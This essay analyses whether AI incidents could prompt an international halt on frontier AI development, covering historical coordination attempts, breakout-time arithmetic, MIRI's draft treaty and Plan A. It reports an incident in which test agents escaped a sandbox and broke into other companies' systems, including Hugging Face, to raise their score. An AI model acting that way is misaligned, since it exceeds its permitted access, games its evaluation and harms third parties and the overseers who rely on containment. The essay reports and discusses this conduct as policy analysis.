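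They may also blame whoever was closest to the event. If one company's system causes harm, the obvious response is to punish that company or make it fix the fault. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post in favour of a halt, considers a scenario in which armed robots confront crowds in a wealthy democracy. The footage would be shocking, but the public might blame the manufacturer and the police and ignore the AI research that made the robots possible.

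An incident can even speed up the race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States spent heavily on rockets and science. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. The same LessWrong post predicts a similar reaction to AI-assisted attacks on power or water supplies, and more enthusiasm than fear after successful military uses of AI.

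Finally, there may be no useful incident. A superintelligent system would be unlikely to make a clumsy attempt to take control and get caught, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a much weaker system, and its lessons may not apply to a superintelligent one.

The LessWrong post lists eight conditions for success. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden, and unexpected. People have to attribute it to AI and turn against further development as a result, and a workable policy has to be ready. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each condition, it would have about a 17% chance of meeting all eight. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions are related and a very severe event could make up for missing one or two. But it shows why one shocking event may not be enough.

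COVID-19 is a discouraging precedent. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues that the response to the pandemic fell short of what the world would need against a worse one. The page on the book's website gives the example of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Experts still argue about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. That possibility alone might have been enough to end the riskiest experiments, which few people carry out and which have brought little benefit, yet most of them continued.

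The same page gives an example of a shock with far-reaching consequences. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to do so. Supporters of a halt could use a small AI disaster in the same way if they were already in government and had a plan. (This is also a reason to worry about what other people might do with one.)

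*Warning shots*, a short essay on the same forum, argues that nobody needs to wait for a disaster. It predicts that politicians will act once they understand that an AI catastrophe, unlike most accidents, would kill them too. It correctly notes that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one. But their first response was to start building the weapons, and leaders who are convinced that AI is extremely powerful may likewise decide to build it.

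### What happened in 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of these arguments. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Over the following months the administration held back several models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another.

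On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company said its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

The summer's main incident became public on 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on the test. Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible.

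OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident as a security failure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later attributed the incident to models that "resort[ed] to misaligned strategies" when tasks were hard, and called it the most severe case of its kind that it had found. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, reports that OpenAI used the term "warning shot", and that METR investigated and found that more than 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

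The incident affected people inside the industry. Axios reports that Altman, previously a leading advocate of faster AI development, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training for a time. Employees published their letter on pacing a week after the disclosure, and Amodei called for a slowdown in September.

By then the subject had reached the United Nations. On 21 September leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which mentions AI systems getting around safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real systems. *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that on 22 September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any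 international scheme to govern it. On 23 September Amodei, Altman and the head of Hugging Face, Clément Delangue, briefed the Security Council. This was the council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What changed and what did not

Between April and late September, the heads of the leading companies began asking the Security Council for help, and many governments agreed with them. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that the companies were right and promised to put control of AI at the centre of the G20's work when Britain leads the group next year.

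The United States and China, the two states that matter most, changed their policies much less. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and warned against dividing the world into rival camps. Neither state signed the declaration of 21 September. The leaders who did sign asked for testing, shared incident reports and work towards an international institution, but did not ask any company to slow down. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks, welcomed the week's statements but wanted licensing, legal liability and a halt to recursive self-improvement.

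The most forceful government action of the year followed the Mythos disclosure, in which the model had shown what it could do but nobody had lost control of it. The resulting restrictions limited the release of models but did not stop companies from building more capable ones. A government can restrict who uses a dangerous model and still hope that its own companies will be first to build the next one.

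The Hugging Face incident met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, and OpenAI's admission left little doubt about the cause, whereas investigators may never establish the cause of a pandemic. But the damage was to computer systems, and there were no injuries for the public to see. There was also no policy ready to adopt. The employees who signed the July letter asked for tools to slow AI down because those tools did not yet exist.

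Some of the predicted excuses also appeared. Muncaster quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas, who blamed the people who designed the experiment and kept it running after the warning signs. That is a reasonable criticism of OpenAI, but it makes the incident look like one company's mistake. Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models reached outside systems during similar tests, which weakens that interpretation. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, also acknowledged to the Security Council that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt.

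Bengio rejected the idea that the companies are trapped in a race. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that the race results from their own choices and that they could slow down now. His view conflicts less with that idea than it seems to, because in an assurance game each side also chooses to race, expecting the other to do the same.

It is hard to say how much of the change the incident caused. Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, and AI systems became much more capable during the year, which would have worried people anyway. Governments may also still be working out their response. So far, though, the evidence suggests that an incident like this one raises the odds of a halt modestly, closer to the 15% in the timing example than to the 40%. An incident that killed people in several countries might raise them far more, but plans should not depend on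 that.

### Four earlier attempts at late coordination

The table compares four well-known attempts to restrain a dangerous technology at short notice. They suggest what helped and what got in the way, but they are too few and too different to give a success rate for AI.

| Case | Parties | How others could see cheating | Time available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939–40 | A handful of laboratories, with one refusal enough to defeat the plan | In the journals, after the damage was done | 11 weeks from the first request to the decisive paper | Failed in 1939, partly worked in 1940 |
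| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 12 states on a UN commission, two of them decisive | International control and inspection of mines and plants | Three years until the first Soviet bomb | No agreement |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Two for the hotline, three to negotiate the ban | Instruments abroad could detect the banned tests | No fixed deadline; nine months from crisis to treaty | Both agreed, but underground tests continued |
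| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | Perhaps a few dozen laboratories | Colleagues, journals and funders would probably notice | No fixed deadline; the pause lasted seven months | Scientists complied, then resumed under safety rules |

### Fission research, 1939–40

Early in 1939 physicists learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that this might lead to a bomb and feared that Germany would build one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, suggesting that laboratories might not publish certain results. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar work in New York, disliked the idea but went along with it. The New York physicists asked a journal to hold back their papers.

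The Paris team published anyway. Joliot-Curie replied in April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. The New York physicists then published as well. On 22 April a second paper from Paris estimated that each split atom released more than three neutrons, easily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Within days, scientists in Göttingen and Hamburg had written to the German authorities about the possibilities.

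Secrecy worked better once the war had begun. In 1940 American physicists set up a committee to screen papers on fission, and Fermi withheld a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used to build a reactor. German physicists later decided against graphite, partly because of a faulty measurement of their own, although historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

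The case resembles AI in that a few laboratories led the field, one refusal was enough to defeat the plan, and nobody could take back a published result. It is most relevant to discoveries about how to train AI more efficiently, which can also spread in a single paper. It is less relevant to a halt, because the physicists wanted to keep knowledge from an enemy, not to stop their own work, and several of them went on to build the bomb. Their early experiments also fitted on a laboratory bench, while training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre that is much harder to hide.

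### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls later. In December, ten of the 12 members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet opposition kept the plan from going any further.

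*Warning shots* mentions this episode as a sign that both governments wanted disarmament, at least officially, and disagreed only on the details. But those details determined which country would be vulnerable in the meantime. The American timetable required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under the Soviet one, the Americans would have given up their bombs without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The Soviet Union was already trying to build one, so Stalin might have refused any plan that included inspection.

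The Americans also misjudged how much time they had. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought a Soviet bomb might take as long as 20 years, but it took three. In terms of the timing example, people who relied on his estimate set *h* much too low.

Of the four cases, this one most resembles the present rivalry over AI. Two hostile states had to agree, the technology had both civilian and military uses, and the state that was behind would have had to accept controls before the leader gave anything up. But in 1946 the leading state made the proposal, whereas in September 2026 the leading state told the Security Council that it wanted no new global governance. An agreement on AI would probably be easier in one respect, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and states would be forgoing a weapon rather than handing one over.

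### The hotline and the test ban, 1963

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Some messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

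The crisis gave both leaders a strong reason to reach an agreement, but work on a test ban had begun almost five years earlier. Talks had stalled because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to check whether suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union were earthquakes or underground explosions. The two sides eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Other countries could detect the other kinds of test from a distance, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

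This made agreement possible but limited what it achieved. Both sides continued testing underground for decades and kept adding to their arsenals. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Like the hotline, the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 didn't require either side to give up any capability. AI has no equivalent of the test ban, partly because training a model doesn't produce fallout that a rival can detect. The Cuban crisis also frightened both leaders at the same time about the same danger. The Hugging Face incident began as an American company's accident, and Chinese officials have given little public sign that it alarmed them in the same way.

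### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The experiments had not harmed anyone, but the group worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

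This is the only one of the four cases in which researchers stopped their own work, and they did so without waiting for a disaster. But the pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the letter that requested it also proposed a meeting to decide what to do next. Most of the scientists relied on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion. Few had money at stake, since Genentech, one of the first companies to use the new technique, was not founded until 1976.

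The voluntary pause among scientists also provided no way to detect a secret weapons programme, let alone prevent one. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar, and at about the same time the Soviet Union was secretly starting a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering.

Like Berg's group, the AI company employees who called for pacing understand the technology and spoke up before any catastrophe. But most scientists lost little more than a few papers to the seven-month delay in 1974. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, so even a short halt could be very expensive, and the people who would lose the most money have a large say in the decision.

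### Waiting and preparing

The two more successful attempts both built on earlier work. By the time the Cuban crisis ended, diplomats had spent years working out what a test ban could include. Without a draft that both sides understood, the goodwill of early 1963 might well have faded before negotiators had a treaty to sign. Molecular biologists had likewise discussed the hazards of their experiments at a conference in 1973, a year before Berg's letter.

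In the timing example, then, the odds of agreement will not rise from 5% to 12% just because a year passes. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments draft agreements in advance, decide which AI risks are unacceptable, and set up private channels between officials and between experts. Governments can do all of this without using up the one attempt. Without this preparation, even after a much worse incident than the one in July, they might be frightened and willing to act but have no agreement ready to sign.

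## What an agreement must do to lower the risk

Governments can sign an agreement, and keep it, without removing the danger, as the 1963 test ban showed. A halt or slowdown in AI development has to pass five tests:

- It covers everyone close to the frontier.
- The parties catch cheating, and respond to it, before it pays.
- Research that makes training cheaper does not undo it.
- People use the time it gains.
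- There is a safe way to end it.

An agreement that passes four of these tests may still not be enough. If everyone keeps a ten-year agreement but nobody learns how to build superintelligence safely in that time, the same danger returns when it ends.

### How long cheating takes

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to reach the forbidden capability after starting to cheat. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, so breakout time is roughly the number of operations needed to train the forbidden system divided by the number a hidden cluster of chips can run each month. If the system needs 10²⁷ operations and the cluster can run 10²⁶ a month, breakout takes ten months. If the other parties need four months to find the cluster and two more to shut it down, they stop the violator four months before breakout. A government that expects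 this has little reason to cheat.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft treaty. Its figures imply that an H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, performs about 10¹⁵ training operations a second. At that rate, the hidden cluster would contain about 38,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as 10,000 H100s, and a cluster of that size would need more than three years to do the same training. So if AI research stood still, cheating would be slow and fairly easy to catch.

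### When training gets cheaper

Now suppose that a year later, researchers have found ways to train the same system with a third of the operations. Breakout on the same hidden cluster then takes about 3.3 months. Detection and response still take six months, so the violator finishes first.

A threefold saving each year is roughly the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. If *B* is the breakout time at the start, *D* is the time needed for detection and response, and training becomes *k* times cheaper each year, the agreement holds for

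ln(*B*/*D*) / ln *k* years.

With *D* at six months, the results are:

| Largest cluster a violator can hide | Breakout at the start | Agreement holds if training gets 3 times cheaper a year | Agreement holds if it gets 1.2 times cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38,000 H100s | 10 months | 6 months | 3 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 years | 1.7 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 32 years | 3.8 years | 23 years |

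If research progresses at its historical rate, learning to find clusters a tenth of the size gains only about two more years, and slowing the research gains much more time than that.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2. A discovery of that size would shorten a ten-month breakout to six weeks, perhaps with no warning. The calculation is crude, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous system needs, but it shows why an agreement based only on counting chips would probably not last long.

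### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft in November 2025. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would set the detailed rules.

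Training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only listed methods. Smaller runs would be unregulated. The upper limit is deliberately low, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

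These limits work only if inspectors know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

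The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training across small sites, or produce better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that never signed, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters.

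### How the draft does on the tests

As written, the draft agreement has good coverage. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps two years before somebody else did. They therefore want every country to join, and the draft would let only members buy AI chips freely. The threat to restrict sales to non-members is credible for now because a few companies control the supply.

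A secret project could evade the draft's rules against hidden clusters by using smuggled chips. The rules would limit undeclared clusters to 16 H100s, which would take about 2,000 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A project that gathered 100,000 of them in one place could perform that many operations in under four months.

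A state could also expel the inspectors and use its declared chips openly. With 100,000 H100s, it would need the same four months. The other states would know immediately, so stopping it would depend on how quickly they acted, which helps to explain why the draft permits military strikes. Destroying the world's AI chips could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues do not think this is clearly worth losing the benefits of existing AI.

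Under the rule for surprise inspections, a country must give access within 24 hours, but only after the executive council agrees unanimously. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would still have its intelligence services and would draw its own conclusions from a veto, but suspicion alone would be weak grounds for bombing a data centre.

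The draft relies on its research ban to limit advances that let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. They admit that a few people working with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. The training limit would also need regular cuts. If training efficiency has kept improving at its historical rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of 2026 achieves about as much as a run of 4 × 10²⁴ did in August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from 2025, took roughly the larger amount to train.

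The plan for using the time is the least developed part. Scher and colleagues expect the world to work on alignment (making AI pursue the aims people intend) and on problems such as unemployment. But researchers would mostly have to do this work with models no more capable than existing ones, so Amodei's objection about studying weak models would apply.

Scher and colleagues suggest ending the halt only after years of demonstrated success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, but they leave the details open. Because the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely, which is the outcome Bostrom fears.

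### Plan A

The AI Futures Project favors slowing AI development over stopping it. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story of what could happen if the United States made good decisions. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes an agreement between the United States and China. The two countries would find almost all existing AI chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and put the chips in data centres that both can audit. They would set a ceiling on AI capability, raise it together in the early 2030s, and pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the best human experts. Those systems would then do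 most of the work on alignment, inside guarded data centres built to contain them even if they are misaligned.

Companies would also have to publish their training code and algorithms, though not their finished models. This "total research transparency" would let outside researchers check whether a system is safe, and let each government see what the other permits. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo thinks the plan needs no global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else could verify what they were doing.

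If one side broke the deal, the other could destroy its data centres. To make such a strike easy, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres as easy targets for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks they might agree if they were paid enough.

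The plan covers the two leading states first and offers the others a share of the benefits. Alexander argues that China would join because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this, because China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but ahead in batteries, robots and electricity, and its leaders may not believe they are about to lose. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the Americans would have more reason to want a deal. That is fair, but both sides must want a deal at the same time.

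Plan A is strongest on how to use the time a slowdown provides. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its co-authors, argues that what people do during a slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Capable AI could do centuries' worth of safety research. Developers that no longer have to race can also accept a "safety tax" by choosing a safer but less efficient design, such as a model that reasons in readable text. The co-author puts the chance of a great future at 95% with ten years of Plan A carried out well, 50% with a crude ten-year limit on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. These are guesses by someone who helped write the plan, but they show how much it relies on good management.

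It also has a definite ending, in which people give AI systems final control over things like nuclear weapons once they are very sure the systems are aligned. The story places this around 2040, and elected leaders keep running everyday policy. If the systems are not aligned, nobody can take control back. One commenter under *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* called a handover in barely more than a decade "indescribably abhorrent".

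### Secret projects

Plan A has to deal with hidden clusters while making its best research public. Alexander reports that the two states could account for 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that if one state hid the remaining 1.5% and built the most dangerous military AI it could, that state would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate must assume the plan slows research. If the cost of training kept falling to a third each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 60,000 in a decade. So the plan steers companies towards improving AI by adding chips, which inspectors can count, instead of inventing better algorithms. Publishing discoveries should help a little, since companies gain less from those their rivals can copy at once.

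A secret project would have a harder time taking the lead during a slowdown than during a halt. During a halt, the permitted systems stay the same, so each improvement the secret project makes brings it closer to overtaking them. Under Plan A, it has to catch up with legal projects that have far more chips and are still advancing.

The risk remains large by Plan A's own estimates. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports a colleague's estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power. It gives a roughly 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and are still substantially uncertain.

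The same co-author compares three ways of handling research:

| Policy | Progress that secret projects could use | Safety-relevant information the public would have |
|---|---|---|
| Publish training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish filtered reports | 24% | 40% |
| Keep algorithms secret | 7% | 0% |

Secrecy would cut the leak by a factor of five but leave the public unable to judge whether a system was safe.

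Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that open research would eventually produce an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that controlling data centres would then be useless. They wanted legal limits on sharing AI research, like those on nuclear secrets, and wanted China and the United States to place officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then learn of any such algorithm, and each could run it in secret. A Plan A author thought that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to such restrictions if they gained political support.

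The disagreement is partly about how likely such a discovery is. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than frontier systems use have been rare. Their rarity is some reassurance for an agreement lasting a year or two, but less for one lasting ten years, because a single such improvement would be enough to undermine it.

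### Plan S

The AI Futures Project also describes four alternatives to Plan A. The United States could sabotage its rivals to gain time (Plan B), spend its lead on safety (Plan C) or race (Plan D). Plan S (for "shut it all down") is a full halt, and MIRI's draft is a detailed version of it.

The main argument against Plan S is that a halt would not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties between the United States and Russia survived for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 7% a year, and a plan that needs thirty years has a one in eight chance of finishing.

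These odds favour a short plan only if ten years are enough. Scher and colleagues doubt they are, because Plan A depends on AI systems to do the alignment research. Early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers and go ahead anyway.

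It is also unclear what people would do with the extra decades. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested using them to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A Plan A author replied that raising everyone's intelligence would be a huge change but was almost impossible within 30 years, and that a few enhanced people might just race faster.

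The two camps disagree less than this suggests. The author told another commenter that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt. Both plans also begin with an agreement between the United States and China, a count of the world's AI chips, and inspectors in the data centres. Governments could do all of this before deciding how long to stop.

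### Which verification methods exist

Verification is how each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement. Most estimates come from people proposing an agreement, and Scher and colleagues use some figures from 2024.

| Method | What it can show | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, heat and power use | Data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more | Now |
| Sales records and compulsory registration | Many smaller clusters | Days for the largest, months or years for the rest |
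| Inspectors, cameras and seals | That chips are present, or switched off | Now |
| Slow cables between chips | That the chips can run existing models but not easily train new ones | Work on refitting data centres has begun |
| Tracking through chip software | Where chips are, unless a state interferes | Perhaps months |
| Plan A's data-centre monitors | What the chips are doing | One to two years |
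| Tamper-resistant controls inside chips | What the chips are doing, without moving them to declared sites | Two to five years, plus time to refit or replace chips |
| Checks on what running models do | Whether AI is doing forbidden research | Unknown |

Existing methods are good at finding large data centres. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Clusters of a few hundred chips are much harder to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material, and similar equipment could confirm that chips are switched off, but not show what they are computing when they are on.

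Governments could therefore set up a crude halt within months by registering the largest data centres, sending inspectors, and shutting down any chips they could not check. MIRI's 120-day deadline looks too optimistic for smaller clusters, since under a timetable in the same document, clusters of 100 H100s would take 100 days to register and clusters of 16 would take until the second year. A halt that lets most chips keep running existing models would need better equipment. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that some of the work on restricting chips to running models is in progress, but much remains to be done. Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost at a few billion dollars, which is small next to what companies spend on data centres.

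The last row of the table has become more important since MIRI wrote its draft. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors can tell the two apart fairly easily. But if existing models can do AI research, a data centre that only runs them may still be used to break the agreement. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. Anthropic's warning in June 2026 about recursive self-improvement suggests this is no longer safe to assume. An agreement signed today would probably have to control how people use models as well as how companies train them, and nobody yet knows how well that can work.

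### Power and surveillance

Either agreement would give governments a great deal of control over a technology that everyone uses. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because they expect between one and ten people to control an aligned superintelligence if a company builds one. Plan A adds that publishing research would let more companies in more countries reach the frontier and let the public see how companies train their systems.

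*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous but Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue on the phone until China gives way. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better design. The objection still matters because each government would be giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy, and would want to know how disputes would be settled before handing over that power.

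The critic is also alarmed by surveillance. Plan A gives governments physical access to the computers that run AI, and by the 2030s those computers would handle most of what people write, plan and decide. The critic says systems with guaranteed privacy could use at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing power worldwide, while systems without it could use up to 100 billion, about a million times as much.

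The author replied that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, that only Plan S could plausibly be less frightening in this respect, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use. If Plan A would work that way, its limits on privacy aren't worth it. A halt needs less access to people's conversations if inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a new model, but not if they also have to check what existing models are doing. MIRI's research ban would also bring surveillance, mainly of AI researchers.

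### Lost benefits

Under MIRI's draft, the world would go without the benefits of more capable general systems during the halt, though the draft allows new models for particular uses, such as self-driving cars.

Plan A promises much more. Alexander expects cures for cancer by 2035 and economic growth of more than 100% a year, and Semafor quotes Kokotajlo as saying "We're not exactly de-growthers". In the story, a yearly payment to every American rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Séb Krier argued that the plan gets much of its economics wrong, including how fast AI would spread through the economy. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects much of his criticism. Mowshowitz considers the economic forecasts too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. That seems right for the safety case, though the promised wealth is also meant to help keep voters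 and governments in the deal.

### A faster race if the agreement collapses

Plan A lets the world build many more chips while limiting software progress. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that this could make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous than having no agreement. Under the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes recursive self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement that would otherwise take a year would then take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Whoever broke the deal could also use every published technique that regulators had banned. Like any backfire, this would do the most harm if the risk without an agreement had been low.

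The plan would deter violations by threatening to destroy the violator's data centres, but Forethought doubts that this would work. The other side would have to detect the violation and act within days, before the violator could copy its new system elsewhere. It would also have to be willing to act, even though it would lose its own data centres in return. The expectation of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would therefore discourage enforcement here. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because once each side had destroyed the other's data centres, only chips in storage would be left, and China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth.

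Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to destroy the data centres without human approval if they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck two economies. The proposal also depends on reliable AI, and the agreement exists because people cannot yet rely on AI.

Forethought also proposes a safer alternative, which is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would then start with far less computing power. However, better software leaks to secret projects and shortens breakout time, as in the threefold example. Forethought still prefers to begin with a chip freeze, because governments can restart chip production later but will be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres once they have built them.

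## What can be done if no agreement is reached

If talks on a halt fail or never begin, a government may learn that a rival will probably be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years. The government can respond to this situation, called the rival AI deployment problem, in three ways. It can let the rival go ahead. It can seek an agreement before deployment about what safety tests the system must pass and what the rival may use it for. Or it can threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes.

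Agreement is attractive because the other two responses look worse. Acquiescence avoids a war, but it leaves the rival to decide how careful to be and whose interests the system will serve. Great powers also rarely accept such a loss of position. The political scientist Graham Allison found that 12 of 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one ended in war. One exception is the United States, which did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were building their first nuclear weapons. Threats need nobody's consent, but they can escalate, and they tend to delay a determined state without stopping it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

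An agreement is hard to reach and hard to trust, so it is only the least bad option. The argument compares the three responses before anyone has tried them, so it is little help to a government that has already tried and failed to reach an agreement.

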